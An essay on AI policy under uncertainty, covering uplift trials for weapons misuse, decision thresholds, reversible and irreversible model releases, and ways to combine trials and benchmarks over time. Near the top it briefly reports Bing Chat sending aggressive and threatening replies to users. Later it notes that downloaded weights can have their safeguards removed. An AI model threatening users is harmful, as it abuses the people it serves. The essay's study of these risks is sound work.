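Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that officials who insist on strong evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose and the evidence officials see isn't a fair sample. After Microsoft's Bing Chat sent aggressive and even threatening replies to some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause.

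A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart in flight in 1986. Nine launches without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in three. Similarly, a model that solves ten tasks out of ten may still fail nearly a third of similar ones.

Demands for more research can also be a delaying tactic, and Casper and colleagues describe how industries used them in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." The "always" goes too far. The warnings in these four cases proved right, so we can't use them to estimate how often early warnings turn out to be wrong.

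Casper and colleagues make a fairly modest proposal. They separate "substantive" rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is process. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it's a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule helps produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

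They also defend using thresholds based on computing power for such rules, arguing that a badly placed threshold merely gives some companies unnecessary paperwork. That is true if the threshold catches too many models, but missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure. Even then, the government would be no worse off than it would be without a rule.

One argument for compulsory documentation also applies to trials. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers they discover, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that takes this advice has a reason not to run a trial that might find a large uplift. If the law requires every large developer to assess its models and publish the results, companies can no longer choose not to find out.

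Safeguards also take time to build. In his post for METR, Righetti separates when a company should start developing a safeguard from when the safeguard has to work reliably. He thinks the filters that now screen for dangerous questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build. Using a filter early also lets a company find out where it goes wrong, for instance by blocking legitimate scientific questions.

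The results of Active Site's trial came out almost eight months after the first participants started. If a company had waited for the results, found them alarming and then spent six months building a filter, its customers would have had the unfiltered model for about 14 months after the trial began. Anyone could have downloaded an equally capable open model well before then, by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag behind.

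Several companies acted without waiting for trial results. According to Bengio and colleagues, they added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Active Site's null result doesn't show that this was a mistake. Whether it was depends on the safeguards' drawbacks and the harm they might have prevented.

### What early rules can cost

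Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to write new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing technology. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he recalls that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that companies then released far more powerful models with little effect on security. He also mentions the fear that faked videos would skew the 2024 US presidential election, and says nobody had found a meaningful example.

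Casado's firm invests in AI, so he has a stake in this, but the false alarms he cites are still a useful counterweight to the tobacco story. However, they concern much weaker systems than today's, and some of the dangers he called hypothetical are no longer hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI in cyberattacks.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a better case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agree that people will misuse AI, but they think a government needs an unusually strong justification to restrict something before it has done harm, especially when the burden falls on the companies that make a tool rather than the people who misuse it.

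They also doubt that governments can keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, but they have been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government that wanted to restrict access for longer would have to keep adding rules, such as licenses for new models and limits on open ones. They ask anyone who favors this approach to specify where the restrictions would stop.

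Their best example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a way for it to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The danger was real, since criminals do use encryption, but officials had no way of knowing how much benefit the restrictions would have prevented.

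Restrictions can even add to the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same one. An attacker who finds a flaw in that model could then exploit all of those products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

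Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, making society better at withstanding attacks. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and help schools and hospitals defend their networks. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, so officials can justify them without settling what any trial showed. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this so far, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. They also concede that early testing of new models, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

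### Where the two sides agree

The dispute is much smaller over particular measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they want officials judging any AI policy to consider its effect on evidence. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize as too vague, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues demand strong evidence only for "highly committal" policy.

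*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that policy should both use evidence and generate it. The report notes that evidence-based policy in medicine has often meant prioritizing randomized trials. It takes a broader view of evidence for AI because the science of testing AI is still immature, and it recommends several kinds of policy that would produce better evidence for later decisions.

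California has followed this pattern. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure. It is harder to decide what evidence should justify a measure that costs much more than disclosure.

### How sure an official needs to be

Doctors face a similar problem when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a threshold for this decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines it as the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. The threshold is lower when leaving the disease untreated would be worse. *Rational decision making in medicine* points out that the threshold turns evidence,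 which comes in degrees, into a decision to act or not.

The same rule works for a government:

act if p × L > C, or equivalently if p > C / L

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss a measure would prevent if so, and C is the cost of the measure, which the government or the public pays either way.

Suppose an official thought it equally likely that AI has no effect on beginners' chances and that it doubles them. Active Site's trial should have lowered the official's probability of a doubling from 50% to 30%. To use invented figures, suppose a filter on dangerous questions costs $5 million, a licensing scheme costs $40 million, and either would prevent $100 million in expected damage if AI does double beginners' chances. At 50%, each measure would prevent $50 million in expected damage, so both were worth having. At 30%, each would prevent $30 million, which still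 justifies the filter but no longer justifies licensing.

The official would need much more evidence to conclude that the filter is a waste of money. To get from 50% to below 5%, she needs evidence at least 19 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles success. Active Site's result was only 2.4 times as likely, so she would need four independent trials that were equally reassuring (2.4³ ≈ 14, 2.4⁴ ≈ 33). To give up on licensing, she needed evidence only 1.5 times as likely. The trial should therefore shift her belief by the same amount in both cases, but that shift is large enough to change only her decision on licensing.

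The rule also helps show how much Kapoor and Narayanan's objection matters. If licensing delayed misuse by only six months out of two years, it would avoid about a quarter of the damage, or $25 million. Its ratio would rise from 0.4 to 1.6, and no probability could justify it. If attackers could get around the filter just as quickly by switching to an open model, the filter's ratio would rise to 0.2. It would still be worth having at a probability of 30%, though by a much smaller margin.

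Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation for AI catastrophes. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable basis for AI. Forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no clear way to quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

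This problem is serious for rare catastrophes but less serious for cheap measures against more likely harms. If reasonable estimates run from 10% to 60%, all of them are above a filter's ratio of 0.05, so the official can justify the filter without choosing among them. If they run from 0.1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the ratio, and the rule doesn't determine whether to act.

Even then, policymakers can use the rule to judge how much a trial should matter. After learning Active Site's result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major man-made outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. For an outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage, a measure that removes 1% of the risk would have been worth $30 million before the trial and $20 million after it. If DNA screening removed that much risk for $10 million a year, the trial would be no reason to stop screening.

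### Choices that nobody can undo

The value of waiting for a trial depends on whether people can still correct a mistake once they have the result. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards whenever it likes. If it releases the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it loses that option. Bengio and colleagues note that websites can take down their copies, which deters casual users. But people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them, remove the safeguards and pass them on.

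Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a trial will settle the question in six months, and delaying the release until then would lose $10 million in benefits. If the company plans to host the model, it could fix the problem once it had the result, so waiting would prevent at most six months of harm, say $20 million. The ratio of lost benefits to prevented harm is 0.5, which is above the 10% chance of danger, so the company should release the model now. If it plans to release the weights, the harm could go on for years and reach, say, $200 million. The ratio is then 0.05, which is below 10%, so the company should wait.

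Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year while companies keep releasing models in between. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But he says in the METR post that this doesn't work when a company can't take a release back, or when the stakes between trials are intolerably high.

Some mistakes can't be undone even when a company hosts its model. It can't take back what users have already learned, and thieves could copy the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

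Holding back an open model may also achieve little if a rival will release an equally capable one in six months anyway. The delay would again avoid only about $20 million of harm, which is too little to justify it. This is why many people want to judge open models by their marginal risk. But many small additions can add up to a large increase in total risk, as Bengio and colleagues warn, even if each looks acceptable at the time. Officials could guard against this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2025, as well as with its latest rival.

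Delaying a model's release also has drawbacks. Open models let researchers look for flaws, let small organizations adapt a system they could never afford to train, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Developers have options between full release and none. They can release a model to progressively larger groups and watch for problems, or remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand. Bengio and colleagues report that removing this material can be ten times as effective as later defenses at stopping people from retraining a model for harm.

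### When to pay for another trial

An official close to the threshold can also gather more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in 1980, and *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the result. The doctor neither tests nor treats if a disease is unlikely enough, and treats without testing if it is likely enough. A test is worthwhile only in between, where its result could change whether the doctor treats.

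The table applies this to the filter and the licensing scheme. It assumes a trial that detects a doubling 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and it leaves out the cost of the trial.

| Measure | Do nothing | Run the trial first | Act without a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (ratio 0.05) | Below 0.3% | 0.3% to 20% | Above 20% |
| Licensing (ratio 0.4) | Below 4% | 4% to 76% | Above 76% |

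At a probability of 30%, the official should introduce the filter now and run the trial before deciding on licensing. Even a null result would lower the probability only to about 8%, which is still high enough to justify the filter, so the trial would not change that decision.

The trial is worth about $13 million for the decision on licensing. Without the trial, the official wouldn't introduce licensing, and the expected damage would be $30 million. With the trial, she would introduce licensing only if the result was positive. The chance of that is 27.5%, so licensing would cost $11 million on average. She would also expect $6 million in damage from dangers the trial had missed, for a total of $17 million.

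A trial with only 36% power, like Active Site's, would miss a doubling most of the time. It would still be worth about $5 million to her, more than the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost. So a small trial can be worth paying for even though its null result deserves little trust.

These figures somewhat overstate the value of trials because they ignore the wait. If the damage and the cost of licensing are spread evenly over two years, and the trial takes eight months, the value of the better trial falls from $13 million to just under $9 million. It falls further if developers have replaced the model by then. During the wait, the official can prepare the licensing scheme without bringing it into force. Drafting the rules and hiring staff might cost a small fraction of the $40 million, so the threshold for preparing the scheme is much lower than the threshold for imposing it.

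### Expiry dates for findings

Each conclusion can carry a review date or an expiry date to keep officials from relying on it once it is outdated. A review date is the deadline for checking whether the conclusion still holds. An expiry date is stricter, because nobody may rely on the conclusion after that date unless someone has renewed it.

The decision threshold helps with choosing the date. The official's 30% applies to the models of summer 2025. Suppose she thinks this figure rises by two percentage points a month as models improve, which is a guess. After five months it reaches 40%, and her conclusion that licensing isn't worth the cost should expire. The five months start on the day the researchers finished collecting data. Active Site published almost six months after its last session, so on these assumptions the conclusion had expired before she could read the paper.

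A rising probability only strengthens the case for the filter, so it gives her no reason to set an expiry date. Reassuring conclusions should therefore generally expire sooner than alarming ones. The filter should still have a review date, in case it blocks too much legitimate science or attackers have found an easy way around it.

Officials also have to decide what happens when a conclusion expires. If the conclusion was reassuring, the sensible default is to bring back safeguards that impose little burden until someone has newer evidence. If a burdensome restriction rests on one alarming trial, it could lapse unless the government makes the case for it again. This would partly address Kapoor and Narayanan's concern that emergency powers become permanent. But a restriction can also lapse because nobody got around to renewing it. Where one lapse could do permanent damage, as with the release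 of model weights, it would be safer to keep the restriction in force and require the government to justify it publicly by a fixed date.

It makes sense to put these dates in official guidance, because a ministry can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. Even experts who review the evidence full-time have found one report a year too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this is why they began publishing updates between editions of their safety report.

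A ministry can sometimes carry out a review without a new trial. It could ask each new model for the advice on materials that the chatbots often got wrong in Active Site's DNA task, and bring the expiry date forward when the answers improve.

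## How separate trials could add up to a body of evidence

Review dates can stop officials from relying on an old trial, but somebody still has to produce newer evidence. Paskov and colleagues conclude from their interviews that no single uplift trial can settle whether an AI system is safe. They want policymakers to rely on several trials with complementary designs and similar conclusions.

More trials are coming. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, reports in *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) that studies involving AI are on track to make up one in five trials in two large economics registries, up from one in thirty less than four years ago. Anthropic has committed $200 million to large trials and program evaluations, though not all of them will study AI. Whether the new trials leave governments better informed depends on how well their results fit together.

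### Why more trials may not add up

Trials of AI's effect on learning are a good example of studies that are too different to combine usefully. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one trial in which 572 students in Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then practiced for about 20 minutes, some with ChatGPT and some with only a web browser. In another, 77 dental students in Cyprus did an assignment on radiation biology. A third added Google's Gemini to half the weekly math lessons in some of 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone for eight weeks. An average of the three effects wouldn't estimate the effect of any use of AI that a minister might pay for.

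Similar trials are much more useful together. The same paper describes two laboratory experiments with German university students learning to program, one with 107 students and one with 69. The effects were 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, and neither was statistically significant. If each experiment split its students evenly between two groups, the standard errors were about 0.19 and 0.24. The usual way to combine such results gives more weight to the more precise one:

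(0.25/0.19² + 0.42/0.24²) / (1/0.19² + 1/0.24²) ≈ 0.32

The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.61, which excludes zero. An official who counted these as two failed trials would miss a probable effect.

Trials of dangerous capabilities are harder to combine. Only about 11 public biology trials have a control group, and their tasks range from answering written questions to growing cells. Many also leave out the numbers needed to combine them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) lists nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four don't give a sample size, and four report only that the effect was not significant, without giving its size. Only the early RAND and OpenAI trials reported both. Averaging the published effects would probably overstate how much AI helps, because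 every missing effect came from a null result.

CGD also warns of "pilotosis," in which many teams run small, uncoordinated pilots of much the same idea. By 2012 Uganda had so many pilots of mobile-phone health services that its government imposed a moratorium on them. Pilots that all measure different outcomes are mostly duplication, but repeating a trial with the same design and measures is still useful because the results of each can be used to correct the other.

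CGD proposes a public registry where researchers would post results before writing a paper, and another for failed pilots, with prizes for people who report them. It also wants technologists and policymakers to join economists on the boards that choose which trials to fund, because academics have little incentive to test an existing program in a new place. It suggests that some trials add a third arm to test a version that a government could afford to run at scale, such as one that uses a cheaper model, which would make the trial a better guide to the full program.

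### What the trials would need to share

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several remedies, most of which require research teams to agree on something in advance.

One way to make separate trials add up is to build a shared library of tasks. Each team now designs and pilots its own, which takes months and produces results that can't be compared across trials. A consortium could share the work, and one interviewee expected "huge economies of scale." The interviewees also recommended scoring the steps within a task, so that a trial can still be informative when few people finish.

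A shared library could also cause every trial to miss the same risks. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on others. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person trial at Los Alamos, argue that uplift isn't well defined until researchers specify the attacker and their resources. They also argue that trials should study how AI changes people's behavior, not just whether uplift occurred. These are good reasons to avoid a single standard test. A sensible compromise would be for each trial to repeat a fixed core of tasks and add a few new ones.

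The uplifts from different trials would be comparable if researchers agreed on control conditions. The interviewees suggested standard bundles of tools for common settings, so that the control arms in two trials of office work would have the same software. Researchers could still add another control arm when a decision requires one.

Keeping model versions fixed is up to the companies that develop them. A developer would guarantee that a model and its settings stay the same for the length of a trial, and would let researchers use that version again later, through a secure system if necessary. Without this, nobody can repeat an old trial to check its results.

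Measuring participants' AI skill would help explain why two trials of the same model disagree. Researchers could test skill at the start and randomize separately within skilled and unskilled groups, so that both arms of the trial have a similar mix of skill. If they used the same test every year, they could also see how quickly the public is learning.

Phased rollouts make recruitment much easier. When an organization can't give everyone a new tool at once, it can draw lots for who gets it first and use those still waiting as the control group. Nobody has to give up AI for good, and the participants are the tool's intended users. The UK's Department for Business and Trade missed this chance when it gave most of its Copilot licenses to volunteers.

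Universities have already done something similar over several rounds. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers three semesters and 7,200 enrollments. Each semester, the researchers randomly assigned newly joined courses to a teaching AI or a control group. In total, 26 courses received the AI and 21 served as controls. This approach doesn't help with misuse, since no government can randomly assign people access to a bioweapons assistant.

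### Why each trial should include an old model

Even trials with the same tasks differ in their participants, graders and luck. Testing an old model alongside the new one, as an anchor, lets researchers separate some of these differences from real progress.

Anthropic has done this in some of its trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift ratios, each of which is the average score with AI divided by the average score without it:

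| Trial | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire bioweapons, for Sonnet 3.7's release | 2.1 | | | |
| Planning to acquire bioweapons, for the Claude 4 release | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | |
| Virus reconstruction, for Opus 4.5's release | 1.32 | | 1.82 | 1.97 |

Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 should be compared within the trial where Anthropic tested them together. Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 in that trial and Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.5, so people with Sonnet 4 scored about 1.13 times as high as people with Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 2.1 when it was new, so an official who saw only the figure for each new model might conclude that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous. For Opus 4, the gain over Sonnet 3.7 is 67% within the shared trial but appears to be only 19% across the two trials.

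Anthropic didn't publish the sample sizes, so much of the gap between 2.1 and 1.5 may be chance. That is another reason not to compare headline figures from different trials.

In symbols, let y be the logarithm of the measured uplift for model m in trial k:

y(m, k) = θ(m) + s(k) + ε

Here θ(m) is the model's typical effect, s(k) is whatever is peculiar to that trial, and ε is sampling error. When researchers subtract the old model's result from the new one's in the same trial, s(k) cancels out if the trial's peculiarities affect both models equally. They don't always, since Opus 4's advantage over Sonnet 3.7 was 38% in the virus trial instead of 67%.

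An anchor also lets researchers separate the effect of better models from the effect of more skilled users, which they couldn't do if the later trial tested only the new model. Suppose that in 2025 an AI model multiplies beginners' success by 1.4. In 2027, the same model multiplies similar beginners' success by 1.8, and a new model multiplies it by 2.7. Uplift has grown by a factor of 2.7/1.4 ≈ 1.9. Of this, a factor of 1.8/1.4 ≈ 1.3 comes from people's greater skill with AI, and the remaining factor of 2.7/1.8 = 1.5 comes from the new model.

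Keeping the same anchor for several years is better than comparing each model with its predecessor. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, a chain of five has a standard error of √5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67, so the total could be off by a factor of almost four. A direct comparison with the anchor has a standard error of 0.3. An open model would make a good anchor because no company can withdraw it. When it becomes too old for participants to take seriously, researchers can run one trial with both the old anchor and its replacement.

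### When pooling hides a trend

Combining old and new trials is risky if the effect has changed. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effectiveness of antibody treatments for COVID-19 changed as new variants appeared. An average over all the trials could make a treatment look useful after it had stopped working. With AI, the average is more likely to understate the current effect.

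Suppose researchers run five trials, one every six months, each as precise as Active Site's combined estimate for a typical laboratory task (a standard error of about 0.32 on the log scale). Suppose also that the true uplift starts at 1.4 and grows by 50% a year, reaching 3.15 by the fifth trial, and that each trial's estimate exactly matches the true uplift at the time.

If an analyst pools the five trials as though they measured the same thing, the estimated uplift is 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 2.8. That interval is narrow, but it excludes the current true value of 3.15. If the analyst fits a trend line instead, the estimate for the latest trial is 3.15, with a much wider interval, from about 1.9 to 5.1, that includes the true value.

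The trend itself takes time to pin down. Its standard error depends on how far the trials are spread out in time, in years from the middle of the series:

0.32 / √(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.20

After two years, the analyst could say that uplift was growing by between 1% and 120% a year. After only two trials, the range would run from a 75% fall to an almost ninefold rise. A government that starts such a series shouldn't expect a usable trend in the first year.

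Pooling is safer for quantities that change slowly, such as the success rate of beginners with only the internet. Combining several control arms would give a much better estimate of that rate than Active Site's five successes alone. Researchers could also pool measurements of how far people misjudge their own speedup. In both cases, it would be wise to check first whether the newest trials differ from the oldest.

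### Benchmarks and forecasts between trials

Munger objected that knowledge can decay faster than it accumulates. According to CGD, the average registered AI trial is due to last 11.3 months, and the leading companies release more than three generations of models in that time. That is more than one generation every four months, so a trial every six months would still fall behind.

Righetti's answer, in his post for METR, is to keep running benchmarks on every model and to use large trials, perhaps twice a year, to check what the benchmark scores mean. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula for the connection:

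U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much the uplift changes when that score rises by a point. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials and use them to predict the uplift of a new model from its scores. If the prediction crossed a threshold set in advance, they would run a new trial.

Here is an invented example with one benchmark. In two trials, a model that scored 45% gave an uplift of 1.4, and a model that scored 60% gave an uplift of 2.0. On the log scale, uplift rose by ln(2.0/1.4) ≈ 0.36 over 15 points. A new model scores 70%. If the pattern continues, its uplift should be about:

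2.0 × exp(0.36 × 10/15) ≈ 2.5

If the threshold for a new trial is 2.5, the ministry should start recruiting.

The main weakness of this method is the shortage of trials. Nobody can estimate six βs from four trials, so a formula with many benchmarks would take years to build. However, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyzes an 84-by-133 table of models' benchmark scores and finds that two underlying factors account for most of the variation, so a formula with one or two summary scores might do almost as well as one with dozens of benchmarks.

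The same paper finds that predictions fail for a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any earlier model. Such a model needs its own trial, as does any model that scores near 100% on the benchmarks. Active Site's null result also suggests that the link between scores and uplift may be weak in the laboratory.

Forecasts made before each trial would show how well the formula works. Righetti calls registered predictions a very useful reference point, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted people to state in advance what each possible result would mean for the real world. After four or five trials, officials would know whether the formula, the superforecasters or the virologists had come closest, and could rely on the best of them until the next trial. They would also know how large the errors typically were. If the forecasts had usually been wrong by a factor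 of two, officials should read a predicted uplift of 2.5 as anything from about 1.25 to 5.

### Reviews that someone keeps up to date

Someone also has to collect the results. In medicine, researchers do this through living systematic reviews, which are summaries of the evidence that they update as new studies appear. Researchers proposed the idea in 2014 because study results typically took between 2.5 and 6.5 years to reach an ordinary review. Natarajan and colleagues give the example of the Pan American Health Organization's review of COVID-19 treatments, which began in April 2020 with 44 studies and covered 924 randomized trials after 48 updates.

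A living review of AI trials could follow the plan in *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, a protocol for reviewing a new class of drugs. The team checks for new evidence every three months but updates the review only if that evidence is likely to make a substantial difference. The review also considers human and non-human studies together, much as an AI review would have to consider uplift trials alongside benchmarks.

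Deciding when to stop updating a review is harder. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* describes a COVID-19 review whose team planned to stop once its estimates were stable or the question no longer mattered. Estimates of AI uplift won't become stable while models keep improving, so an AI review would need a different rule, which could be to retire results about a model once nobody uses it but keep results about people. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting standard, calls for teams to publish their plan for ending a review, so that readers know when to stop expecting updates.

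Many living reviews, which are meant to be updated as new studies appear, are rarely or never updated. Cochrane published 25 on COVID-19, and just over half never had an update. A survey of 76 living reviews found a median of two versions each. Updating can take up to 32 hours a month, and teams often run out of money or time. AI may help, since in one test it cut the simulated work of screening studies by 65% to 85%. Officials should still check the date of a review's last search before assuming it is current.

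Frequent updates also raise the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a government promises to tighten safeguards as soon as the combined evidence shows a statistically significant uplift. If AI had no effect and the review tested the combined evidence at the usual 5% level after each of five equally large trials, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. Statisticians can reduce this risk by setting a stricter standard for each test. Natarajan and colleagues note that such methods matter mainly when a result triggers a decision, and that a review meant only to summarize the current evidence may not need them.

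### Whether the trials can be fast and large enough

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year at that price would cost $3.8 million. That is a small sum for a government, and Righetti thinks the real constraint is skilled staff, especially people who can organize a large trial. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, but a permanent team could reuse the tasks, ethics approvals and laboratory.

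Money and staff wouldn't make up for a poor choice of outcome. If AI doubled beginners' odds of completing all three of Active Site's core tasks, five or six trials the size of Active Site's would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At two trials a year, that would take almost three years, and the models in the first trial would be obsolete by then. Two trials would be enough to detect the same effect on growing cells, a task at which more than half of the participants succeeded. A series should therefore concentrate on outcomes that a fair number of people achieve and treat completion of all the tasks as a secondary outcome.

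Righetti says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. It is easy to organize, but it leaves fewer people in each group. If Active Site had divided its 153 people among three groups instead of two, each comparison would have been about 22% less precise. To avoid that loss, a trial that adds an anchor model needs either more people or a design in which each person uses both models on different tasks.

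Written plans are faster to produce than laboratory work, but experts have to grade them. Gupta and colleagues ran their trial of attack planning at Amazon, where they invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had access to AI, for a total of more than 2,000 gradings. Amazon could then reuse the test. After adding safeguards against the radiological uplift it had found, the company retested the model against the same thresholds and found that it no longer exceeded them. Gupta and colleagues expect that they will need to adjust the thresholds as models improve, which would make new results hard to compare with old ones unless someone also rescored the old results against the new thresholds.

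Control arms without AI are the part of a trial most likely to fail, as METR's recruitment problems showed. Misuse trials can still include them for now, because researchers can pay beginners and supervise them in a laboratory. For office work, the realistic comparison is increasingly between a new model and an old one. If earlier trials measured the old model against no AI, it can serve as an anchor. Researchers can then multiply the two uplifts to estimate the new model's total effect, although each added comparison increases the error.

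The schedule also has to fit the companies' plans. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The limit would stop a company from using a much more capable model to improve future ones for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), and a government agency could extend the wait.

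Active Site's laboratory sessions spanned 57 days. An eight-week trial would fit into the proposed wait with 3 to 33 days to spare, if the participants were ready on the first day and the analysis took less than a month. Active Site took far longer than a month to publish, but a permanent team could probably report the main numbers much sooner because it would have written the analysis in advance.

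But the wait doesn't apply to releasing a model to the public, so a biology trial that finished during the wait could still end after people had started using the model. The wait would better suit a trial of how much the model speeds up AI research, which is the danger Amodei wants to limit. For now, Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That is long enough to run benchmarks and update a forecast, but not to run an eight-week trial. A company that kept to 14 days would have to rely on the benchmark formula, so researchers would need to test that formula in earlier trials.

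### Who could pay for the trials and run them

No single company has much reason to pay for a shared series of trials, since its rivals would benefit too. Paskov and colleagues think public and philanthropic funders are best placed to support such work. Righetti suggests that either companies pool money or government AI safety institutes run the trials.

For dangerous capabilities, it would probably be best for companies to pay a compulsory fee and for a government institute to choose the team, tasks and dates. A voluntary pool would be quicker to set up, but a company could leave it after an awkward result. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the institutes to keep a secure registry of trial plans and results, which would let them compare companies without publishing details that could help an attacker.

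In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that resembles part of this. It would require developers to test their most capable models, engage outside evaluators and disclose the results. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator. These reports would fit Righetti's schedule well, because each one could include the latest trial.

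Ministries can run their own trials of ordinary office tools, since they already decide which staff get a new tool first. They have shown little interest so far. CGD found that 10.7% of AI trials in the main economics registry involved a government, compared with 14.1% of all trials there.

Confidentiality needn't prevent any of this. Companies and security agencies have good reasons to hide the details of a task about weapons, but rarely to hide the size of the trial. Even for a secret task, an institute could publish the model version, the test dates, what the control group was allowed to use, and how many people took part and succeeded in each group.
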